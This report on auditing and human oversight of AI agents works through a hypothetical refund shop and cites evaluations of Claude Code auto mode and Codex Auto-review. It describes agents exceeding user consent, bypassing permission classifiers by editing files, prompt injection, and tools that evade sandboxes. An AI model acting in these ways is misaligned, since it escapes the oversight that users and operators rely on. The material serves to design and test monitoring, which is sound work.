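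DEMM has five maturity levels. At the two lowest, people assemble the evidence by hand on request. At Level 3, the system records the properties by design. At Level 4, the organisation has tested the records against a set of questions, and at Level 5 it continuously monitors whether the records can still be used to answer those questions. The weakest property that the questions depend on sets the overall level.

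The shop can test its own log in a similar way. Goujon suggests drawing actions at random and asking someone who wasn't involved to work out, from the log alone, why the agent acted, which options it rejected and which policy authorised the action. The log passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of clear cases is above 85%. In a sample of 40 refunds, at least 39 would have to be clear.

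Even a perfect record doesn't show that an action was acceptable. The $480 refund to a fraudster would have a named agent, a valid rule and a complete set of entries. To catch the fraud, the audit needs evidence of what happened next, such as that the laptop was never returned.

### Fixed tests and a model that reads the record

Unlike the policy engine, the audit can wait for evidence. Two weeks after a refund, for example, warehouse records show whether the goods arrived. Fixed tests can check for missing returns, approvals that an agent used twice, or refunds and vouchers that together exceed the price of an order.

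Other violations appear only in text. The shop's handbook forbids the agent to promise compensation by email, but no field in the log records whether an email contains such a promise. A language model can read the day's 1,960 emails and flag the ones that probably do. It will miss some promises and flag some harmless apologies.

The model should have independent records to compare with the agent's account. Goujon rates an agent's recorded reasoning as strong evidence for finding errors and gradual drift, but as no evidence if an attacker controls the component that produces it. In his authorisation rules, information an agent supplies about itself can add a restriction but never remove one. The same rule works for the audit, where an odd explanation can make a refund more suspicious but a convincing one shouldn't clear it.

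### Ten violations in 100,000 calls

Suppose a larger company logs 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are violations. Its AI reviewer catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable calls. These two rates are assumptions, and a real company would have to measure them for its own reviewer.

| | Violations | Acceptable calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 500 | 509.5 |
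| Not flagged | 0.5 | 99,490 | 99,490.5 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

share of alerts that are right = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 500) = 1.9%

Only about one alert in 54 flags a real violation. Acceptable calls outnumber violations by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false alerts than true ones. Catching every violation would barely help, because there would still be 500 false alerts.

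This may be good enough for a review queue. At 90 seconds each, the alerts take 12.7 hours a day to review, a little more than two reviewers can handle. Reading all 100,000 calls would take 2,500 hours. In *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) count such work as part of a "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of keeping an unpredictable agent within acceptable bounds. They suggest tracking it per completed transaction. Here, review time averages less than half a second per call across all 100,000 calls.

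Reviewers will still miss some violations. If they recognise 60% of the ones they see, they would find 5.7 of the 10, and long runs of false alerts may lower that percentage.

The same detector would be too disruptive if every alert stopped an agent. A stop would occur every 2.8 minutes on average. If someone needs ten minutes to check and restart the agent, total downtime would be 85 hours a day. A company with 100 agents would lose about 51 minutes per agent per day, nearly always because of false alarms.

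For half of its stops to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 acceptable calls. For nine in ten to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 95,000. Goujon's general target for wrongly denied actions is below 0.5%, which would allow up to 500 false denials a day at this volume. His 0.05% target for real-time healthcare would still allow up to 50.

A fixed test can be accurate enough to trigger an automatic stop when it checks for the violation itself. A $640 refund either has a valid approval or doesn't, and most false alarms come from late or faulty records, which the shop can fix. Automatic stops should depend on tests like this, while the model's findings should go to the review queue. At most, the model might hold a single action until a person reviews it.

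### Exception overload in accounting

Accountants have had this problem for about 30 years. In continuous auditing, an "exception" is a transaction that looks suspicious but may not be an error. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and describes pilot systems that produced more exceptions than auditors could investigate. Some organisations went back to sampling or switched their systems off.

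*Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*, an article on continuous controls monitoring, similarly reports that the internal IT audit department of Siemens in the United States worried that auditors would ignore alarms or turn them off. Participants in the article's own study saw the risk of an alarm flood as a key barrier to adoption, particularly when nobody clearly understood what a test was for.

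Svanberg and colleagues blame the combination of rare real errors and systems built on fixed rules. If a rule flags payments above $50,000 and produces 10,000 exceptions, the auditor can raise the limit to $75,000 but won't know how many exceptions remain until they run the system again. Svanberg and colleagues propose a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that each transaction is an error. Auditors then choose a cut-off probability, which determines how many cases they have to investigate.

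Their criticism applies mainly to rules that detect signs of trouble, such as a large amount or a new supplier, which many legitimate payments also have. A missing approval is itself the violation, so a fixed test for it doesn't produce as many false alarms.

Learning probabilities from data requires enough known errors. Svanberg and colleagues worked with pension records at a Swedish government agency, where 3 to 7% of entries contained errors. They recommend at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%, and they advise against using the method when the rate is below 0.5%. The company with 10 violations in 100,000 daily calls has a rate of 0.01%, far below these thresholds. It would need 100 days to collect 1,000 examples even if it found every violation.

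The refund shop is better placed to train a model. Of its 2,000 refunds a day, 40 (2%) are unwanted, so it could collect 1,000 examples in 25 days if it identified them all. It might use the model to find common kinds of refund fraud and rely on fixed tests for rare violations such as bypasses.

Ranking alerts by how suspicious they are also helps. Svanberg and colleagues summarise a study of duplicate payments in a US county, in which auditors who checked the most suspicious 15% of exceptions found between four-sevenths and three-quarters of the errors. A random 15% would have contained about 15% of them. In *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, Jans and Hosseinpour instead include a human expert in their framework to handle the large number of alarms.

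Automatic responses remove the need for a person to read every alert, but they don't prevent false alerts. Customers whose refunds the system has wrongly stopped now bear the burden instead of auditors.

### Five responses

The strength of the audit's response should depend on how much harm the finding suggests, how certain the finding is, and whether the harm is continuing. One refund without an approval calls for a repair. If ten appear within an hour, refunds are probably bypassing the enforcement point, and the audit should block that route before repairing them.

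The table orders the responses by severity and applies them to the refund agent.

| Response | What happens | Can the shop undo it? | Cost if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The case joins the review queue | Yes, by closing the case | About 90 seconds of review |
| Hold the next action | The customer's next refund waits for a person | Yes, by releasing it | One customer waits |
| Withdraw a permission | The agent can answer customers but not pay refunds | Yes, but a backlog remains | About 83 refunds an hour wait |
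| Reverse the action | The shop cancels the refund or recovers the money | Sometimes | A customer loses money the shop owed |
| Stop the agent | All its work ends | Yes, after checking unfinished tasks | About 417 actions an hour don't happen |

Severity and reversibility don't match exactly. Restoring a permission takes moments, but the shop may lose an honest customer by taking back $640, even if it returns the money the next day. The shop should automate a reversal only when the records leave little doubt, as when the payment system sent the same refund twice, and should send other reversals to a person.

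An action can also have several consequences to undo. If the agent refunded a laptop, cancelled its replacement and updated the stock, recovering the money reverses only the refund. Goujon has the system undo such steps in reverse order. He wants every action an agent takes without human approval to be reversible within five minutes, and requires a person to approve anything irreversible beforehand. An email can't meet that standard, because the customer will still have read the promise even if the shop sends a correction.

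An agent can keep working after it loses a permission. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a system can automatically reduce an agent's autonomy when warning signals cross a threshold, so that the agent proposes actions instead of carrying them out. The system could also switch the agent to a more reliable model or stop it until someone has revalidated it. If the refund agent had to propose every refund, it would create about two hours of review work per hour. Reviewers might be able to handle that in the afternoon but not at three in the morning.

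The audit should apply restrictions at the enforcement point, not through instructions to the agent's model. It should also let an action already under way finish, or record that it was interrupted. Otherwise the shop may pay a refund without marking the order as refunded, and pay it again after the restart.

### Who can restart an agent

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. In Goujon's design, any of three people can trigger the emergency stop: the person who sets the agents' goals and limits, the person who audits the policies, or the head of information security. The stop works independently of the authorisation system, so a fault in that system can't disable it.

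Goujon lets one person tighten a rule immediately but requires two signatures to loosen one. A restart restores permissions, so it should also need two people. One should know how the shop fixed the fault, and the other shouldn't be responsible for the agent's output. The agent must not be able to restart itself, and the audit shouldn't restart it just because the alerts have stopped, since a stopped agent produces no alerts.

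Before the restart, the shop should rerun its tests on everything the agent did while the fault was present. Goujon's procedure for compromised keys includes a similar step, in which the system uses the sealed logs to recheck every action in the suspect period. Deciding how far back to go can be hard, because a fault may have gone unnoticed for much longer than one audit cycle.

Under the rule, a shop that operates all night must either keep two suitable people on call or let refunds wait until morning after every automatic stop.

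### Needless stops and silent misses

A faulty audit can do damage faster than a faulty agent. Suppose the payment provider changes its date format, and the audit can no longer match any refund with the log. It treats all 2,000 as bypasses and starts reversing them. When every match fails at once, the cause is more likely to be a data problem than 2,000 separate violations, so it is safer to hold new refunds and call a person. The shop can also limit how many refunds the audit may reverse, and how many agents it may stop, without confirmation from a person.

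Automatic systems can also react to each other. In Goujon's hypothetical example, one agent requests more computing capacity and another adds servers. A security agent detects that the new servers are unsigned and has them isolated as intruders, so the first agent requests more capacity again. To prevent such cycles, he lets a decision reverse the previous one only if it brings a minimum improvement. The shop could adopt a simpler rule that the audit can't change the same permission twice in an hour unless a person is involved.

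Missed violations are harder to notice because they produce no alert. The detector in the example misses one every two days on average. Random sampling worked for refunds, where 2% were unwanted, but it is almost useless here because a sample of 100 unflagged calls has about a 0.05% chance of containing a missed violation.

The shop can instead plant violations every day, as it does to test its reviewers, and count how many the audit catches. This also shows whether the audit has stopped running. Goujon considers a validation step that never refuses anything a warning sign, and a month without audit findings is one too.

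For independent assurance, an outsider should choose the planted cases and not tell the audit's developers what they are.

### When the audit shares the agent's model

If the agent and the audit use the same model, they may make the same mistake. A model that treats "we'll make this right" as a harmless courtesy when writing an email may do the same when checking one. The record also includes the customer's message, so any text in it that misled the agent may mislead the audit too.

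The earlier example shows how much it matters that a second detector's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates checks all 509.5 alerts. If its errors are unrelated to the first one's, it confirms about 9 of the 9.5 true alerts and only 2.5 of the 500 false ones, so 78% of the confirmed alerts are true. If it makes exactly the same errors, it confirms every alert and the share of true alerts stays at 1.9%.

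Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Two different models may both flag a legitimate refund because it is unusual. Adding a different model still helps, but adding different evidence probably helps more, because a test that compares payment records with warehouse records doesn't depend on how any model reads an email.

### Rules that retune themselves

The last step in the loop is to learn from the findings. In *Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing*, Tojiboyev (2025) proposes using confirmed misstatements to update existing audit rules or create new ones. This can reveal risks that auditors didn't know about. The shop's audit findings might show, for example, that many fraudulent refunds go to accounts whose address changed the day before.

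Letting the system adopt such changes by itself is dangerous, especially if it also learns from the alerts that reviewers dismiss. With 98% of alerts false, tired reviewers may start closing them unread. The system then counts each closed alert as evidence that the action was acceptable and stops flagging similar actions. The queue gets shorter, and the dashboard shows fewer violations. Overall accuracy won't reveal the problem, because a detector that never flags anything is right about 99.99% of the company's calls.

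Any change that loosens a test should therefore require a person's approval. Mavračić's format has a section for version control and sign-off, and auditors can compare two versions to see what changed. Goujon's two-signature rule also covers this case. If loosening a rule proves to be a mistake, under his approach the organisation reissues the old text as a new version, so the history shows both changes.

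The audit can still do most of the preparation. It can draft the new rule, run it on last month's log and list the alerts that would appear or disappear. The list should have a separate section for confirmed violations that the new rule would have missed, since even one may be a reason to reject the rule.

Goujon allows restrictions to take effect immediately because refusing an action by default creates no new security risk. Refusing an action can still harm customers, so an automatic restriction on refunds should expire after a day unless someone confirms it.

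Some findings should change the policy engine instead of the audit. If the audit keeps finding split refunds, for example, a running total at the enforcement point will stop them before the shop has to recover any money.

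## Deciding which human reviews can be automated

A supervisor who approves the $640 refund does several jobs at once. She checks the amount against the rule, judges whether the customer's story is believable, commits the shop to the payment, and becomes the person who can explain it if someone complains. She may also notice that the limit itself is badly set. Software is better than she is at checking the amount, but it can't replace her as the person who explains the payment, so the shop has to decide separately whether to automate each job.

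| What the reviewer does | In the refund shop | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a known rule | Compares $640 with the $500 limit | Yes, if it has the facts the rule depends on |
| Judges a case no rule foresaw | Doubts a refund note that mentions a product recall | Partly, with many misses when instructions are vague |
| Notices that the rule is wrong | Realises that split refunds avoid the limit | It can find symptoms, but a person has to decide |
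| Authorises a serious act | Commits the shop to a large payment | No, but it can apply limits that a person authorised in advance |
| Answers to the person affected | Hears a complaint and can change the decision | No, but it can prepare the file |

### Checking a known rule

Besides being consistent, a policy engine can fail safely. In the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, a timeout, an error or a missing rule always leads to a denial, whereas a hurried supervisor who can't find the rule may well approve. They also cite a joint advisory from US and allied cybersecurity agencies, which recommends evaluating the policy at every call instead of once when the agent starts. Only software can do that at thousands of calls a day.

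However, the facts that a rule depends on may be hidden. This happens often with coding agents, which work through shell commands, lines of text that tell a computer which programs to run. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command "make clean && make", which deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a separate file that the command doesn't show. An approver that reads only the command therefore can't apply even a well-known rule like the one against deleting source code.

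The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox, a sealed environment without network access, before deciding whether to keep the result. It records which files the command changed, which credentials it read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason. Each decision takes about three seconds.

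Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly destroyed a protected file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
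| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the model could prevent harm only by blocking most harmless commands too. Model quality still mattered. With a weaker model, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The shop could use this method for a change to its stock database, which it can rehearse and undo, but not for a payment or an email, which can't be rolled back. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious tool might detect the sandbox and delay any harmful action, and neither of their test sets included this kind of attack.

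### Judging a case no rule foresaw

The best-documented attempt to automate judgement is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before it ran commands or changed files. In auto mode, a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier decides whether to allow these actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which reading files and editing files inside the project need no approval. Most other actions, including shell commands, go through a fast check that errs towards blocking, and any action it flags gets a slower check with written reasoning. The classifier that runs these checks receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so a persuasive agent or a malicious web page has less chance of influencing it. After three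 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an equivalent. It works in a sandbox and must ask before doing anything outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent reviews these requests in place of the user, while the sandbox and its limits stay the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and Codex stopped to ask the user in three cases.

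Both companies have published error rates, which they measured themselves on their own test sets:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 calls by employees | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks or leaks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

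In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user agreed to. A prompt injection is text an attacker plants to redirect the agent. The columns aren't comparable because their test cases differ. Auto-review's 0.7% also rises to 9.8% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those misses minor. The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also applies to an early version of auto mode, and Anthropic's later announcement gives no new figure for the same test.

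In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic reports that it tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change made the results worse overall.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode with 128 prompts that had a clear goal but left the target, the scope or the risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. One reason is that 36.8% of the agents' 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Even among the 160 actions the classifier evaluated, it let through 70.3% of the unwanted ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

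Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested a version from April 2026 or earlier. No people took the same test, but the user who wrote the prompt has an advantage over any classifier because she knows which files she meant. When a vague instruction makes a case unclear, it makes sense to ask the person who gave it.

Better evidence helps less with these cases than with hidden effects. When Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier inside Claude Code with Caper, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden effects, but only from 14.8% to 10.0% on 682 more varied tasks. (They used an OpenAI model as the classifier in both setups, so these rates don't describe Anthropic's own product.)

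### People and auto mode on the same commands

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and Team plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe.

A controlled study in the same announcement is more informative. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Auto mode judged the same commands.

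| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the commands and the testers caught 13.6%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

The study probably exaggerates the gap. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake wouldn't have affected them, and Yan's participants refused 60% of the actions that went beyond their task. The announcement also gives no false-block rate for either side in this study, and an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%. But a difference of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss, and the testers were in a similar position to an employee who clears a queue for someone else.

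The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who work on sensitive systems may prefer manual approval. The harm ratings also came from a model.

Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to evaluate prompt injections. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with no approval step. The result for Codex is a better test of automated review. With full access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released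 a new version of Auto-review, which could change that result.

### When both checks miss the same thing

The shop might hope to get the best of both by having a person review whatever the software allows. If two checks each miss 10% of unwanted actions, only 1% should get past both (0.1 × 0.1). That holds only if their misses are independent. In general, for miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂,

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

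where *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, the second check adds nothing and the share is 10%.

The table from Anthropic's study shows some correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's. Testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the misses had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, and would have interrupted them 116 times, plus once for every safe command that auto mode allowed.

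A likely reason is that both judged the same text, and a command that looks harmless to a model often looks harmless to a person. Automation bias would probably raise the correlation further if the person knew that the software had approved the command. *The CASE Framework* describes the same danger among agents that share an underlying model, and recommends using different models on critical paths or proving that their failures are independent. A supervisor who reviews what the policy engine allowed should likewise have information the engine lacked, for example from the customer's photograph or a phone call to the warehouse.

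### Noticing that the rule is wrong

Auto mode had a questionable rule. Anthropic let file edits inside the project skip the classifier because users can review and undo them later. Ji and colleagues found that when the command agents expected to use wasn't available, they often got the same result by editing a file. On clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of unwanted actions. The software applied its rule correctly every time, so finding the gap took people who asked what the rule was for.

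Software can speed up the search. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, passed the successful ones to Anthropic and recommended changes. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the code it was protecting, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never received some of those attacks, so the improvement wasn't limited to known cases. People still had to decide what counted as a failure and what to change.

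None of these comparisons can show whether software would find a bad rule unaided, because each one scores a system against predetermined answers, and a bad rule is a mistake in those answers.

Automation also removes the people most likely to notice that a rule is wrong. Employees who handled every refund would soon hear about a faulty laptop or a new kind of fraud. Once the policy engine approves the $60 refunds, people read only the ones that fall in the random sample of 100 refunds a day. The sample partly makes up for this if reviewers are asked whether the shop should have paid each refund, because their answers can reveal a bad rule. Asking only whether the refund satisfies the rule would repeat the engine's work.

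### Authorising a serious act

Even if a classifier could predict almost perfectly which payments a manager would approve, its predictions wouldn't be approvals. Authorising a payment commits the shop to it, and the shop gives that power to particular people. Software can verify that one of them has approved a payment, or apply an approval given in advance, such as the $500 limit.

People still make some decisions in Anthropic's own product. The classifier's "hard deny" rules block acts such as sending code or passwords outside the organisation. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own rules. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

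That advice seems to conflict with a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. How well people review may depend on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans. The higher rate suggests that they read the plans, though it doesn't show how well they catch errors, because many of the rejections may be matters of taste. A supervisor should therefore approve the whole settlement of a complaint (say, a $640 refund, a cancelled replacement and no voucher) rather than three separate calls.

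### Answering to the person affected

When the agent refuses a refund, the customer may want a reason, a chance to add facts, and someone who can change the decision. Software can collect the log entries, draft the explanation and reopen the case when new evidence arrives, but it can't take responsibility for the outcome because it has no job, money or reputation to lose.

This conclusion follows from what accountability means and, in some cases, from the law; no experiment supports it. The shop needs a named person with the time and authority to overrule the agent. That person should be the manager responsible for the rule, since a supervisor who had 90 seconds to review the case can explain their decision but not the policy behind it.

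### What rules and reviewers cost

Suppose the same shop, with 2,000 refunds a day, has the following invented costs. Each day, nine foreseeable bad refunds cost $300 each. Once in 100 days, the agent does something nobody foresaw, which costs *L* dollars. For example, it accepts a customer's claim that a laptop is a fire hazard and writes in the refund note that the shop has recalled the model. If 600 owners then claim back $640 each, *L* is $384,000.

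Rules catch 85% of foreseeable bad refunds but no unforeseen acts. People catch 70% of both kinds, and each review takes 90 seconds, which costs $1 at $40 an hour. The cost of running the rules is negligible.

With rules alone, the shop loses 15% of $2,700 a day plus the full cost of the unforeseen act. With full review and no rules, it pays $2,000 for the reviews and loses 30% of both amounts. It could also keep the rules and have people review only 40 refunds that software flags as unusual.

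| Arrangement | Average daily cost | If *L* is $384,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 405 + *L*/100 | $4,245 |
| Full review | 2,810 + 0.3*L*/100 | $3,962 |
| Rules and 40 selected reviews, if the 40 include the unforeseen act | 445 + 0.3*L*/100 | $1,597 |
| Rules and 40 selected reviews, if they don't | 445 + *L*/100 | $4,285 |

Rules alone and full review cost the same when *L* is about $344,000. Below that, reviewing everything costs more than it saves. Selected review is much cheaper than either if the selection works. With *L* at $384,000, it costs less than full review if the selection has at least a 12% chance of including the unforeseen act. A random 40 out of 2,000 would have a 2% chance. It is hard to say whether software can do six times better than chance, because an unforeseen act may look ordinary. For example, the false recall might accompany a normal refund for a normal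 laptop.

The comparison is a little unfair to reviewers, because no company would turn off its rules to pay for them. If a company uses both rules and full review, and their misses are independent, the daily cost is about 2,122 + 0.3*L*/100, which is lower than the cost of rules alone once *L* exceeds about $245,000.

The assumption that people catch 70% is generous, though. If they catch 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, full review beats rules alone only when *L* exceeds about $2.9 million. The frequency of the unforeseen act is also a guess. If it happens once in 1,000 days, every break-even value of *L* is ten times higher. The shop can test its reviewers with planted refunds, but it has no way to measure how often an unforeseen act will happen. A shop that couldn't survive losing *L* should also pay for more review than average losses alone would justify.

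### Approving actions or setting limits

Those who want to replace case-by-case approval first point to the speed and volume of agents' work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that agents soon produce more code than people can oversee thoroughly. Claude Code can delegate work to as many as a thousand copies of itself in one run (Soldani, 2026, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*), too many for anyone to follow action by action.

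The stronger argument for automating reviews is that people bypass them when a system asks too often. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that nearly half of active command-line users have written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Without an automated reviewer, these users would realistically have no review.

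Neither point applies to rare and serious acts. The shop's 100 refunds above $500 take 2.5 hours a day to review, however fast the agent works. Irreversible acts can also wait for review, even when the agent proposes them quickly. Even developers of automated approvers accept this case for keeping a person in consequential decisions. Wu and colleagues recommend using Caper together with human review when the stakes are high. But a required signature can become a formality, so the case for human review needs evidence that the reviewers catch errors.

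*The CASE Framework* offers a third answer: people set the boundaries and are accountable for the consequences, while software handles individual cases. People approve individual actions only if those actions belong to a high-consequence class. The sandbox around Codex works in much the same way. In OpenAI's example, it settled 93% of the actions before any reviewer was involved.

The framework supports this with the law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems that a regulator's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. The paper concludes that unaided human oversight of agents "fails mathematically". One of its formulas requires *H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*O*), where *H*(*O*) is the variety of the oversight and *H*(*A*) that of the agents' behaviour. But the right-hand side is the information that the two share, which can never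 exceed *H*(*O*). The condition therefore holds even for bad oversight, so it can't show that oversight fails. A reviewer also doesn't need a different response to every refund, because "pay", "refuse" and "ask" cover nearly all of them. Workload and measured miss rates make a strong enough practical case for setting limits without the theorem.

Limits can fail because people set them badly. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. An organisation should therefore set the important limits centrally. According to Soldani, a centrally managed policy is the only kind that individual Claude Code users cannot switch off.

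*The CASE Framework* also proposes adjusting the limits to the agent's performance. The organisation sets an error budget, the number of bad decisions it will tolerate, and the agent gets more autonomy while errors stay well within the budget and less as they use it up. If the shop wants 99.5% of its 2,000 daily refunds to be right, the budget is 10 bad refunds a day. Reducing autonomy automatically is reasonable, but increasing it automatically is riskier because the shop discovers many bad refunds weeks later and undercounts its errors until then.

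### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so limits and a working stop button may satisfy it. One exception is remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

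The EU has postponed these duties through a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *The CASE Framework* and some trade articles still give the old date of August 2026. An agent that refunds laptops is probably not high-risk, but one that decides whether a customer may pay in instalments could be.

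Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Refusing someone a loan is significant enough for the article to apply, but refusing a $60 refund probably isn't. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a token human review doesn't exempt a decision from the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a log of eight-second approvals would be poor evidence that they do.

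Singapore's IMDA released a framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) call it the only formal framework of its kind they could find. It is guidance, not legislation. Like *The CASE Framework*, it holds people accountable without requiring them to watch every workflow.

US banks have less guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued SR 26-2, which covers managing model risk, but Joshi and colleagues report that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. Under the guidance, each bank is still responsible for governing the excluded systems, so a bank that lets an agent approve payments must decide for itself which reviews need a person and be ready to defend that decision to its examiners.

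## Testing the controls before changing level

Before the policy engine decides refunds that people now review, the shop needs evidence that the engine makes fewer costly mistakes than the reviewers do. The shop can get much of that evidence from a parallel run, in which the engine records an answer for every refund but the enforcement point carries out the reviewer's decision. The reviewers must not see the engine's answers, because automation bias would make them agree with the engine too often.

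### Comparing the engine with the reviewers

Suppose the run lasts ten days and covers 20,000 refunds, of which 400 are unwanted. The engine misses 10% of unwanted refunds and stops 5% of acceptable ones. The reviewers miss 40% and refuse 1% of acceptable refunds. If the two make unrelated errors, the results are:

| | Unwanted | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop the refund | 216 | 10 | 226 |
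| Only the engine stops it | 144 | 970 | 1,114 |
| Only the reviewer stops it | 24 | 186 | 210 |
| Both allow it | 16 | 18,434 | 18,450 |

At first the shop knows only the totals. To split the disagreements into unwanted and acceptable refunds, someone has to settle all 1,324 using evidence that neither side had, such as whether the customer returned the laptop. That person shouldn't know which side stopped the refund. At three minutes each, the job takes about 66 hours.

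In this example, the engine catches 144 unwanted refunds that the reviewers missed, and the reviewers catch 24 that the engine missed. Each of those 24 points to a missing rule or fact. The engine also wrongly stops 970 refunds that the reviewers would have paid, and the shop should find out why before customers have to wait for their money.

The comparison can't reveal the 16 unwanted refunds that both allowed. If both miss the same refunds, there could be as many as 40, which is every unwanted refund the engine misses. The shop has to plant violations to find these misses.

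A parallel run also can't show how anyone reacts to a refusal, because the engine doesn't refuse anything during the run. A blocked agent may try again with smaller amounts, and a fraudster who reaches the limit learns what it is.

### How many violations to plant

A planted violation is a test refund that the shop knows the engine should stop. If the engine misses a share *p* of violations, it catches all *n* planted ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the shop needs a test that an engine with a 1% miss rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

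0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The engine therefore has to catch 299 planted violations without a miss. The 3/*n* shortcut comes from the same formula, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. The shortcut also works for missing log entries.

| Miss rate to rule out | Plantings needed with no misses | Plantings needed with one miss | Unwanted refunds paid at that rate |
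|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 4 a day |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 2 every five days |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,750 | 1 every 25 days |

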